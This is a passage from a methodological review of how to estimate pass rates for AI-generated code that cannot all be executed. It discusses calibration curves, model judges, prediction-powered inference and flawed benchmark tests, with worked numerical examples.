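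The other two systems are more informative because their pass rates differ from the 87.4% of the system that supplied the labels, and both failed the audit. For GPT-4o mini, the average residual was −0.065, so the curve predicted a pass rate of about 80.9 + 6.5 = 87.4%, the same as the system that supplied the labels. For the system with deliberate faults, the average residual was −0.280, so the curve predicted about 84%. These predictions are approximate because the residuals have sampling errors of a few points, but the curve seems to have missed most or all of GPT-4o mini's 6.5-point drop in pass rate and most of the faulty system's 31-point drop.

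Landesberg and Narayan attribute the first failure to GPT-4o mini judging its own programs. Favouritism may have contributed, but a judge that can barely tell passing programs from failing ones would produce the same result. They attribute the second to a lack of data, since 31% of the faulty system's programs scored lower than nine tenths of the ordinary system's. The judge's scores evidently reflected some difference between the two systems. But the curve was fitted to ordinary GPT-4o programs, and many of those with low scores probably passed anyway.

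This experiment used executed code and as few as 49 labels, but its procedure differed from the evaluator's. The score was a judge's estimate instead of a similarity to a reference, the curve was isotonic instead of logistic, and Landesberg and Narayan report no interval coverage for it. Their error figures also exclude the two systems that failed the audit. Every program in the experiment could be run, so it did not test the case where programs lack outcomes because packages or licences are missing.

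### Leaving out a whole repository

Hiding all the outcomes from one source is a stricter test than hiding outcomes at random, because the curve has to work on a kind of item that wasn't used to fit it. He et al. tested this way when predicting whether a coding agent would find the files that needed changing. Using 499 tasks from 12 code repositories, they fitted a logistic model on 11 repositories, predicted the outcomes in the twelfth, and repeated this until each repository had been left out once.

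The model used seven features of the task and the repository, with a prior that pulled each coefficient towards zero. Its calibration error was only 0.015, but it ranked the tasks no better than chance.

Both can be true because the agent failed on only 30 of the 499 tasks, and 15 of those failures came from one repository, the web framework Django. With Django left out, the model had to learn seven coefficients from the other 15 failures. Six of the repositories had no failures.

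Success rates ranged from 88.6% to 100% across the twelve repositories, so predicting each repository's rate from the average of the other eleven would have been off by at most 6.5 points. A model that had learned nothing about individual tasks could therefore recover the averages quite well, much as the MBPP curve did for systems with equal pass rates. He and colleagues treat the forecast as a negative result. In addition, the study defined success as finding the right files, and an agent that does so can still write a patch that fails its tests.

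### Small random samples combined with scores

Studies of prediction-powered inference also hide known outcomes, but they choose the labelled items at random from the same population as the rest. They therefore test how much precision a score adds and whether the intervals contain the true value as often as claimed, but not whether a curve fitted to one group works on another.

In *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) tested several versions on two kinds of text. One data set had 2,728 machine-written summaries, which people had rated both for whether the source document supports them and for whether they capture its main ideas. The other had answers from two question-answering systems, with 1,000 human ratings and 3,000 automatic ones. With 300 human ratings, the average widths of the 95% intervals over 1,000 trials were:

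| Method | Summaries, support | Summaries, main ideas | First answering system | Second answering system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings only | 0.112 | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.112 |
| PPI | 0.098 | 0.104 | 0.099 | 0.096 |
| PPI++ | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| PPI in five score groups | 0.094 | 0.100 | 0.084 | 0.080 |

All of these methods had coverage of at least 95%, but how much they narrowed the interval varied widely. For the main ideas of summaries, plain PPI made the interval only 3% narrower. For the second answering system, using five score groups made it 29% narrower, about as much as doubling the number of human ratings would.

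With 40 labels instead of 300, all these widths would be about 2.7 times as large. Human ratings alone would give an interval about 0.30 wide, and PPI++ would give one of 0.24 to 0.27 if its advantage persisted. Splitting the labels into five groups would leave about eight in each. Hofer and colleagues found that the grouped version became better than plain PPI only somewhere between 100 and 150 labels, so it is a poor choice for a few dozen programs.

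When an algorithm chose both the groups and their number from the labelled data, coverage fell to between 86% and 92%. An evaluator who tries several scores or groupings on the same 40 outcomes and keeps the one with the narrowest interval risks the same loss of coverage.

A companion study by Fisch and colleagues used ten groups and 1,000 trials per setting. It also chose how many items to label in each group, in proportion to

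w_k σ_k

where w_k is the group's share of all items and σ_k is the spread of the prediction errors within it. The errors are unknown before labelling, so they estimated σ_k from the automatic rater's own stated probabilities. On the summaries rated for support, 300 human ratings gave about as narrow an interval as 600 would have without the automatic rater. The widths from Hofer and colleagues for the same kind of rating imply a value of about 430 for five groups without this choice of labels.

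Of the 400 programs in the batch, 226 have a score of 0.4 and 174 have a score of 0.8. If the two groups pass 40% and 80% of the time, their outcomes have standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.40. Under the rule, the evaluator would run about 25 low-scoring and 15 high-scoring programs, instead of the 23 and 17 that match the group sizes. This would change the precision only slightly, because pass/fail outcomes vary about equally in both groups unless a group's pass rate is close to 0% or 100%.

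Gao and colleagues tested smaller samples in their study of machine translation. They treated six data sets, each with between 1,098 and 1,955 source texts, as complete populations. In each of 1,000 trials they kept 20 to 200 human ratings, hid another 800, and estimated the difference in quality between two translation systems. Intervals based only on an automatic rater called GEMBA were narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. PPI intervals with the same rater contained it close to 95% of the time and were consistently narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

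Significance tests were less reliable. In a simulation with heavy-tailed ratings and few labels, the standard PPI test too often found a difference between equally good systems. The test relies on a bell curve, which fits poorly in that case, and it estimates its variance from the same few labels that determine the weight on the predictions. Gao and colleagues propose a permutation test instead, which randomly reverses the signs of the differences between the two systems and checks how unusual the observed result is. This test doesn't rely on a bell curve, but it assumes that the differences are symmetrically distributed.

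Rating both systems on the same texts also helped, just as it helps to compare two coding models on the same tasks. Using different texts for the two systems raised the variance of the PPI estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the data set.

A score can contain useful information and still add no precision. Xu and Sun show this with a small example in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026). The outcome is Y = X + noise, where X follows a bell curve around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the prediction is

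f = (X − 1)² − 1

The prediction rises with the outcome when X is above 1 and falls as the outcome rises when X is below 1. These opposite relationships cancel, so the overall correlation is zero and PPI++ gives the predictions no weight. Using only the predictions for X above 1 reduces the variance by up to 16%. Correlations could cancel in a similar way if a similarity score rose with correctness in one programming language and fell as correctness rose in another.

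Xu and Sun propose using the labelled data to estimate where the predictions help, and using the predictions only in those cases. With a few dozen outcomes, an evaluator could hardly identify those cases unless the grouping was obvious in advance, such as by programming language. Xu and Sun also note, citing earlier work, that the gains from PPI++ are often small or negligible in practice.

An evaluator may want to use the results so far to choose which program to run next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts PPI to leaderboards where each comparison is chosen this way. The method weights each outcome by the inverse of its known selection probability.

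### An experiment on programs that are hard to run

None of these studies fits a logistic curve to the similarity scores of a few dozen executed programs and checks it on programs that an ordinary evaluator could not have run. The experiment is feasible, but someone has to do the work that the evaluator wanted to avoid:

1. Collect batches of about 400 generated programs from different models, languages and kinds of project, and build whatever environment each program needs.
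2. Run every program against its tests and record the true pass rate of each batch.
3. Compute each program's similarity to a reference solution.
4. Reveal 40 outcomes, chosen only from the programs that run on a standard machine without extra packages, licences or services.
5. Fit the curve, predict the pass rate of the whole batch, and compute an interval by refitting the curve on resampled data.
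6. Compare the estimate and the interval with the true pass rate.

Step 4 makes this a test of the procedure. Short, self-contained tasks such as those in MBPP are unsuitable because few of their programs need anything that a standard machine lacks. For comparison, the researchers should also reveal 40 outcomes at random from each batch. If the curve works on the random sample but not on the restricted one, the problem is the restriction rather than the score or the sample size.

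The researchers should also test whether the curve estimates a batch's pass rate more accurately than the pass rate of the 40 executed programs does. The MBPP results show why comparing the curve with raw scores is not enough. The test is informative only in batches where the executed and unexecuted programs pass at clearly different rates, so the researchers should report those batches separately.

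The number of batches matters more than the number of repeated draws. Drawing 40 programs from the same batch a thousand times measures sampling error precisely, but every draw has the same obstacles and nearly the same hidden programs. By the earlier calculation, a 10-point gap between executed and unexecuted programs with equal scores lowers coverage from 95% to about 83%. With 50 batches, coverage of 95% would have a standard error of about 3 points, so that drop of about 12 points would be visible.

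For each batch, the researchers should also publish how much more or less often the hidden programs pass than executed programs with the same score. An evaluator with a similar batch could then use the observed range of these differences to set the shift δ in a sensitivity analysis, instead of guessing it, as evaluators do now.

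## Reports from projects where some code could not be tested

When a project cannot test part of its code, it also cannot check an estimate of that part's pass rate, because nobody knows the true rate. Project reports can still show how well a substitute for testing worked on code that had tests, and how teams dealt with missing test results.

### A judge calibrated on tested changes

With AutoRefine, Shahidi and colleagues at Meta calibrate a model judge on code changes that have tests, so that it can also score similar changes that have none. A logistic curve leaves the score as it is and converts it into a probability. AutoRefine changes the judge itself by rewriting its instructions:

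1. The judge reads each training change and predicts whether it passed.
2. A second model compares the judge's reasoning with the test results wherever the two disagree, and proposes edits to the instructions. It must pair every new reason to fail a change with a new reason to pass one, so that the judge does not drift towards rejecting everything.
3. After at most five rounds, a separate validation set determines which version of the instructions to keep.

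Of the 417 tested changes, 127 were used for training, 85 for validation and 85, including 13 that had failed, for the final test. The other 120 were passes, which were left out so that failures made up about 30% of the training set. The judge had no access to the tests, but it could compare each change with a reference patch, which Meta's engineers had put into production for the same task.

Because failures were rare, a judge that passed everything would agree with 72 of the 85 test results. Shahidi and colleagues therefore measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

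π = (A − E)/(1 − E)

Here A is the observed share of agreement and E is the share expected by chance. For the judge that passes everything, A is 72/85 = 0.847. Its verdicts and the test results together contain 157 passes out of 170, or 92.35%, so E is 0.9235² + 0.0765² = 0.859. This gives a π of −0.08.

Calibration raised π from 0.36 to 0.60. The judge caught 64% of failures, up from 50%, and accepted 95% of passing changes, up from 89%. With the original score, even the best threshold for the test set gave a π of only 0.42.

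This experiment checks verdicts on tested changes and does not estimate a pass rate for untested ones. The judge's approval rate would not be a safe estimate. On the test set it would be about 86%, close to the true 85%, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections nearly cancel. If only half of the untested changes were correct, the same error rates would give an approval rate of

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.36 ≈ 0.66

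The Rogan–Gladen correction would bring this back to 0.50 if the judge made errors at the same rates on untested changes. But the 64% comes from only 13 failures, and the Wilson interval for 8 failures caught out of 13 runs from 0.36 to 0.82.

### Failures that do not show in the code

A team often has no reference patch for an untested change, especially if the work is new. When Shahidi and colleagues withheld the reference patches, the calibrated judge reached a π of only 0.35 and caught 5 of 13 failures. Even these figures may be too favourable, because they come from the validation set, which was also used to choose the instructions.

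To find out whether the failures were visible in the code, the researchers gave a model each change and its outcome and asked it to explain the outcome from the change alone, or abstain if it found no explanation. The model explained every pass but only one of the 13 failures. The other 12 changes looked correct, and only the hidden tests revealed a problem.

Engineers did little better when two teams reviewed 56 changes without knowing the outcomes, spending about five minutes on each. Of the 36 failures, one team recognized 3 and the other recognized 4. The teams rated failing changes correct 54% of the time and passing changes correct 53% of the time (21 of 40 ratings), so their approval was almost no help in predicting the outcome. The 56 changes were not a random sample, and a longer review might have found more failures.

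A calibration curve cannot get around this problem, because scores that barely differ between passing and failing programs produce a nearly flat curve.

### Older changes and merge decisions

Shahidi and colleagues also recalibrated the judge for an agent that makes code run faster, using engineers' decisions to merge or abandon each change instead of test results. On 17 recent changes, π rose by 0.35, from 0.16 to 0.51 (95% interval for the increase, 0.00 to 0.74). On 16 older changes, π fell from 0.50 to −0.02.

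These 16 changes came from an earlier version of the agent's workflow, as did the changes used to tune the previous judge. Three kinds of optimization accounted for 12 of the 16 but only 3 of the 17 recent changes. The samples are tiny, but one would expect a drop like this when the changes being judged differ from those used for calibration. Untested changes could differ from tested ones in the same way.

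Merge decisions also depend on things other than correctness. Reviewers gave a reason for abandoning 57 of the changes, but cited a problem visible in the code for only 27 of them. Other changes were duplicates, had been superseded, or were closed by a clean-up program because they were old. A curve fitted to such decisions predicts how many changes engineers will merge, and some of the changes they abandon may work correctly.

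### When only a few runs are missing

Worst-case bounds are of little use when 90% of a batch's outcomes are unknown, but they can be conclusive when very few are. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a new training method for coding agents with a simplified version of it. Agents trained with each method made eight attempts at each of 500 tasks. Those trained with the full method solved 38.30% and those trained with the simplified one 35.83%, a difference of 2.47 percentage points.

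Two attempts were missing for the full method and seven for the simplified one. Xu and colleagues counted all nine as failures, which favoured their own full method because the simplified method had more missing attempts. They then checked the case least favourable to the full method, in which both of its missing attempts fail and all seven of the simplified method's succeed. Each attempt is 1/4,000 of the total, or 0.025 percentage points, so the simplified method gains 0.175 points and the full method's lead shrinks to 2.30 points.

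The missing attempts therefore matter much less than the choice of tasks. Resampling the tasks gave the lead a 95% interval of 0.95 to 4.03 points. But it would not have taken many more missing attempts to change the conclusion. If about 99 of the rival's 4,000 attempts (2.5%) had been missing, the same worst case would have erased the lead.

Xue, He and colleagues (2026), in *OceanCoder*, trained a model to write ocean-engineering simulations. If a licence problem or a system timeout interrupted a simulation, they excluded that program and the other three written for the same task, which removed 12 of 450 groups of four. This avoided penalising a program for a fault in the system. Estimating a pass rate this way would be riskier, because it assumes that interrupted programs are correct as often as the others. Long simulations are more likely to time out, and may also be harder to write correctly.

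### Programs that run but are wrong

Some teams can run every program but can't easily check the results, so they may be tempted to record only whether each program ran. Three projects that also recorded whether the results were correct show how much the two rates can differ.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, tested programs for industrial controllers, which repeatedly read sensors, compute, and update their outputs. A program passed only if its outputs matched those of a reference program after every cycle. Of 9,632 programs, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% passed. In a subset where the researchers separated the causes of failure, nearly all the programs that compiled but did not pass had run and produced wrong outputs.

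Xue and colleagues had models write programs for OrcaFlex, a simulation package for structures such as moorings and pipelines. They accepted a program only if it set up the specified physical system, completed the analysis and reported the right results. Of the 100 programs they inspected by hand, 70 had run, but 22 of those were wrong. Sixteen of the 22 simulated the wrong system, for instance with a line 55 mm thick instead of 70 mm, and the other six extracted the wrong result.

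*Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) reports on 450 scripts that three small models wrote for safety calculations on building sites. Of the 384 that ran, 174 (45.3%) gave no error message but failed to apply US safety rules correctly. One script classed a scaffold plank with a strength of 500 pounds as safe for two workers with a combined weight of 360 pounds, although the rules require a strength of four times the load, or 1,440 pounds.

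| Programs | Ran | Correct | Correct among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers, reference of up to 20 lines | 90.8%* | 87.2% | 96% |
| Controllers, reference of over 80 lines | 72.7%* | 48.6% | 67% |
| Ocean simulations, OceanCoder | 70.5% | 51.4% | 73% |
| Ocean simulations, ChatGPT-6 Sol | 27.5% | 7.8% | 28% |
| Safety scripts, GPT-4o mini | 94.7% | 41.3% | 44% |
| Safety scripts, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.0% | 44.0% | 65% |

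*Compiled.

A curve fitted to whether programs ran would estimate the share that run (the table's second column). No fixed factor converts that to the share that are correct (the third column), because the proportion of running programs that were correct varies from 28% to 96%. It differs even within one project: applying OceanCoder's 73% to ChatGPT-6 Sol would predict that 20% of its programs are correct, instead of 7.8%.

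For controller programs, the gap between the compile rate and the pass rate grows from 3.7 percentage points for tasks with the shortest reference programs to 24.1 points for the 27 tasks with the longest. The gap is larger in two groups defined by the source of the tasks, but those groups contain only three and four tasks. The ranking of models can also depend on whether scripts are judged by running or by being correct. GPT-4o mini's safety scripts ran far more often than Claude 3.5 Haiku's but were correct slightly less often.

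The correctness figures for the safety scripts are less certain than the others because a model graded the scripts using what it had learned about the rules in training. Two software developers graded 90 of the scripts and largely agreed with the model, but neither was a safety specialist. The models that wrote the scripts were also small, and newer models have since outperformed them.

People are not necessarily better at telling whether a program will work. For *SCCGBench*, the benchmark of programs that call web services, two annotators judged whether each of 100 generated programs could run successfully. Their answers matched the automated check 55% of the time, and Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance much as Scott's π does, was only 0.05. The annotators did far better on narrower questions, with κ between 0.86 and 1.00 when they checked separately whether a program used the right host,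 the right address on that host and the right type of request.

The broad question may have caused part of the disagreement, because a program that calls the wrong service can still run. In a small trial with live services, five of nine requests that the automated check had rejected reached a different address on the same host and received a successful reply.

Similarity scores can also be misleading. In the benchmark, a simple baseline that copied existing code written for the most similar request had the highest CodeBLEU score of the seven methods compared, but none of its programs sent the right request.

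### Tests that give the wrong verdict

Even a complete set of test results can misrepresent how many programs are correct, because tests can accept wrong programs or reject correct ones.

Researchers first paid close attention to tests that were too lenient. Xue and colleagues note that EvalPlus showed in 2023 how additional tests expose errors that the original suites had missed. In a recent example, comparing only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 controller programs with known errors. One of the 98 was meant to shift four stored bits by one place but copied the new value into all four. A later reset cleared the bits, so the final outputs were correct.

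Overly strict tests have since become a serious problem for benchmarks of strong models. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of 138 audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for.

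OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so they were not a random sample and the 59.4% does not apply to all 500 problems in the benchmark. Even if the other 362 had no flaws, about 16% of the benchmark (roughly 82 problems) would be flawed.

Such flaws can lower some models' pass rates more than others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that had not learned it could write equally good code and fail.

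*SciCode-Verified* (2026) documents 262 defects in 63 of the 64 problems in SciCode, a benchmark of research programming tasks. Twelve models that had solved 45% to 60% of the steps on the original benchmark solved 84% to 98% on the corrected one, and their ranking could change. Some defects were in the task descriptions, so part of the improvement may come from clearer instructions rather than fairer tests.

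Defective tests also distort a judge's measured error rates. Dong used SciCode results to measure how often a model auditor flags correct and faulty code, but warns that some code labelled faulty may be correct. If the auditor rightly accepts such code, it appears to have missed an error. Any correction that uses these error rates, such as Rogan–Gladen, is then also wrong.

For *SciCodePile* (2026), reviewers checked the test suites for 40 of the 200 tasks, chosen at random, and found that 34 fully matched their task descriptions. That is a share of 0.85, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.71 to 0.93.

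The strictness of a comparison can matter as much as what is compared. Of the 100 OrcaFlex programs that Xue and colleagues inspected, 48 were correct. Checking only whether a program ran would have accepted 70. Comparing raw outputs with the reference would have accepted only 35, rejecting 13 correct programs. Ten of those 13 differed from the reference only in labels with no physical meaning, and two gave the same direction as the reference but on the other side of the 0°/360° boundary.

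### How two wrong labels change the estimate

In the batch of 400, a 5% labelling error means that two of the 40 executed programs are labelled with the wrong outcome. The effect on the calibration curve depends on which two. The table shows what the estimates would be if the evaluator corrected the errors.

| Errors in the 40 outcomes | Executed pass rate, corrected | Curve's estimate for the batch, corrected |
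|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.574 |
| Tests rejected two correct programs scoring 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.687 |
| Tests rejected two correct programs scoring 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.603 |
| Tests accepted two wrong programs scoring 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.461 |
| Tests accepted two wrong programs scoring 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.545 |
| Tests rejected one correct program scoring 0.4 and accepted one wrong program scoring 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.616 |

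In the second row, for example, six of the ten low-scoring programs pass instead of four. The curve then predicts that 216 × 0.6 + 144 × 0.8 = 244.8 of the unexecuted programs will pass. Adding the 30 programs that passed when run gives 274.8 out of 400, or 0.687.

Two wrong labels change the executed pass rate by at most 5 percentage points, but they can change the estimate for the batch by 11 points. The ten low-scoring programs determine the prediction for 216 others, so an error in one of them changes the batch estimate much more than an error in another executed program. In the last row, the two errors cancel in the executed pass rate but still change the batch estimate by 4 points.

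The confidence intervals do not account for errors in the tests, because every formula and bootstrap resample treats the recorded outcomes as correct. An evaluator who knew how often the tests were wrong could correct the executed pass rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula, applying it to the test suite instead of the judge. If the tests misjudged 5% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, an observed pass rate of 0.70 would correspond to a corrected rate of (0.70 + 0.95 − 1)/0.90 = 0.72.

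With only 40 outcomes, the evaluator can instead check each one by hand, starting with the ten low-scoring programs. The engineers at Meta found that reading the code alone may not be enough. For a failed program, the evaluator should look at which test failed and whether the task description asked for the behavior it tests. Wrong passes are harder to find because there is no failed test to examine. When Shahidi and colleagues deliberately reversed a quarter of the merge decisions, their model set aside 13 of the 24 merged changes mislabelled as abandoned, but only 3 of the 22 abandoned changes mislabelled as merged.
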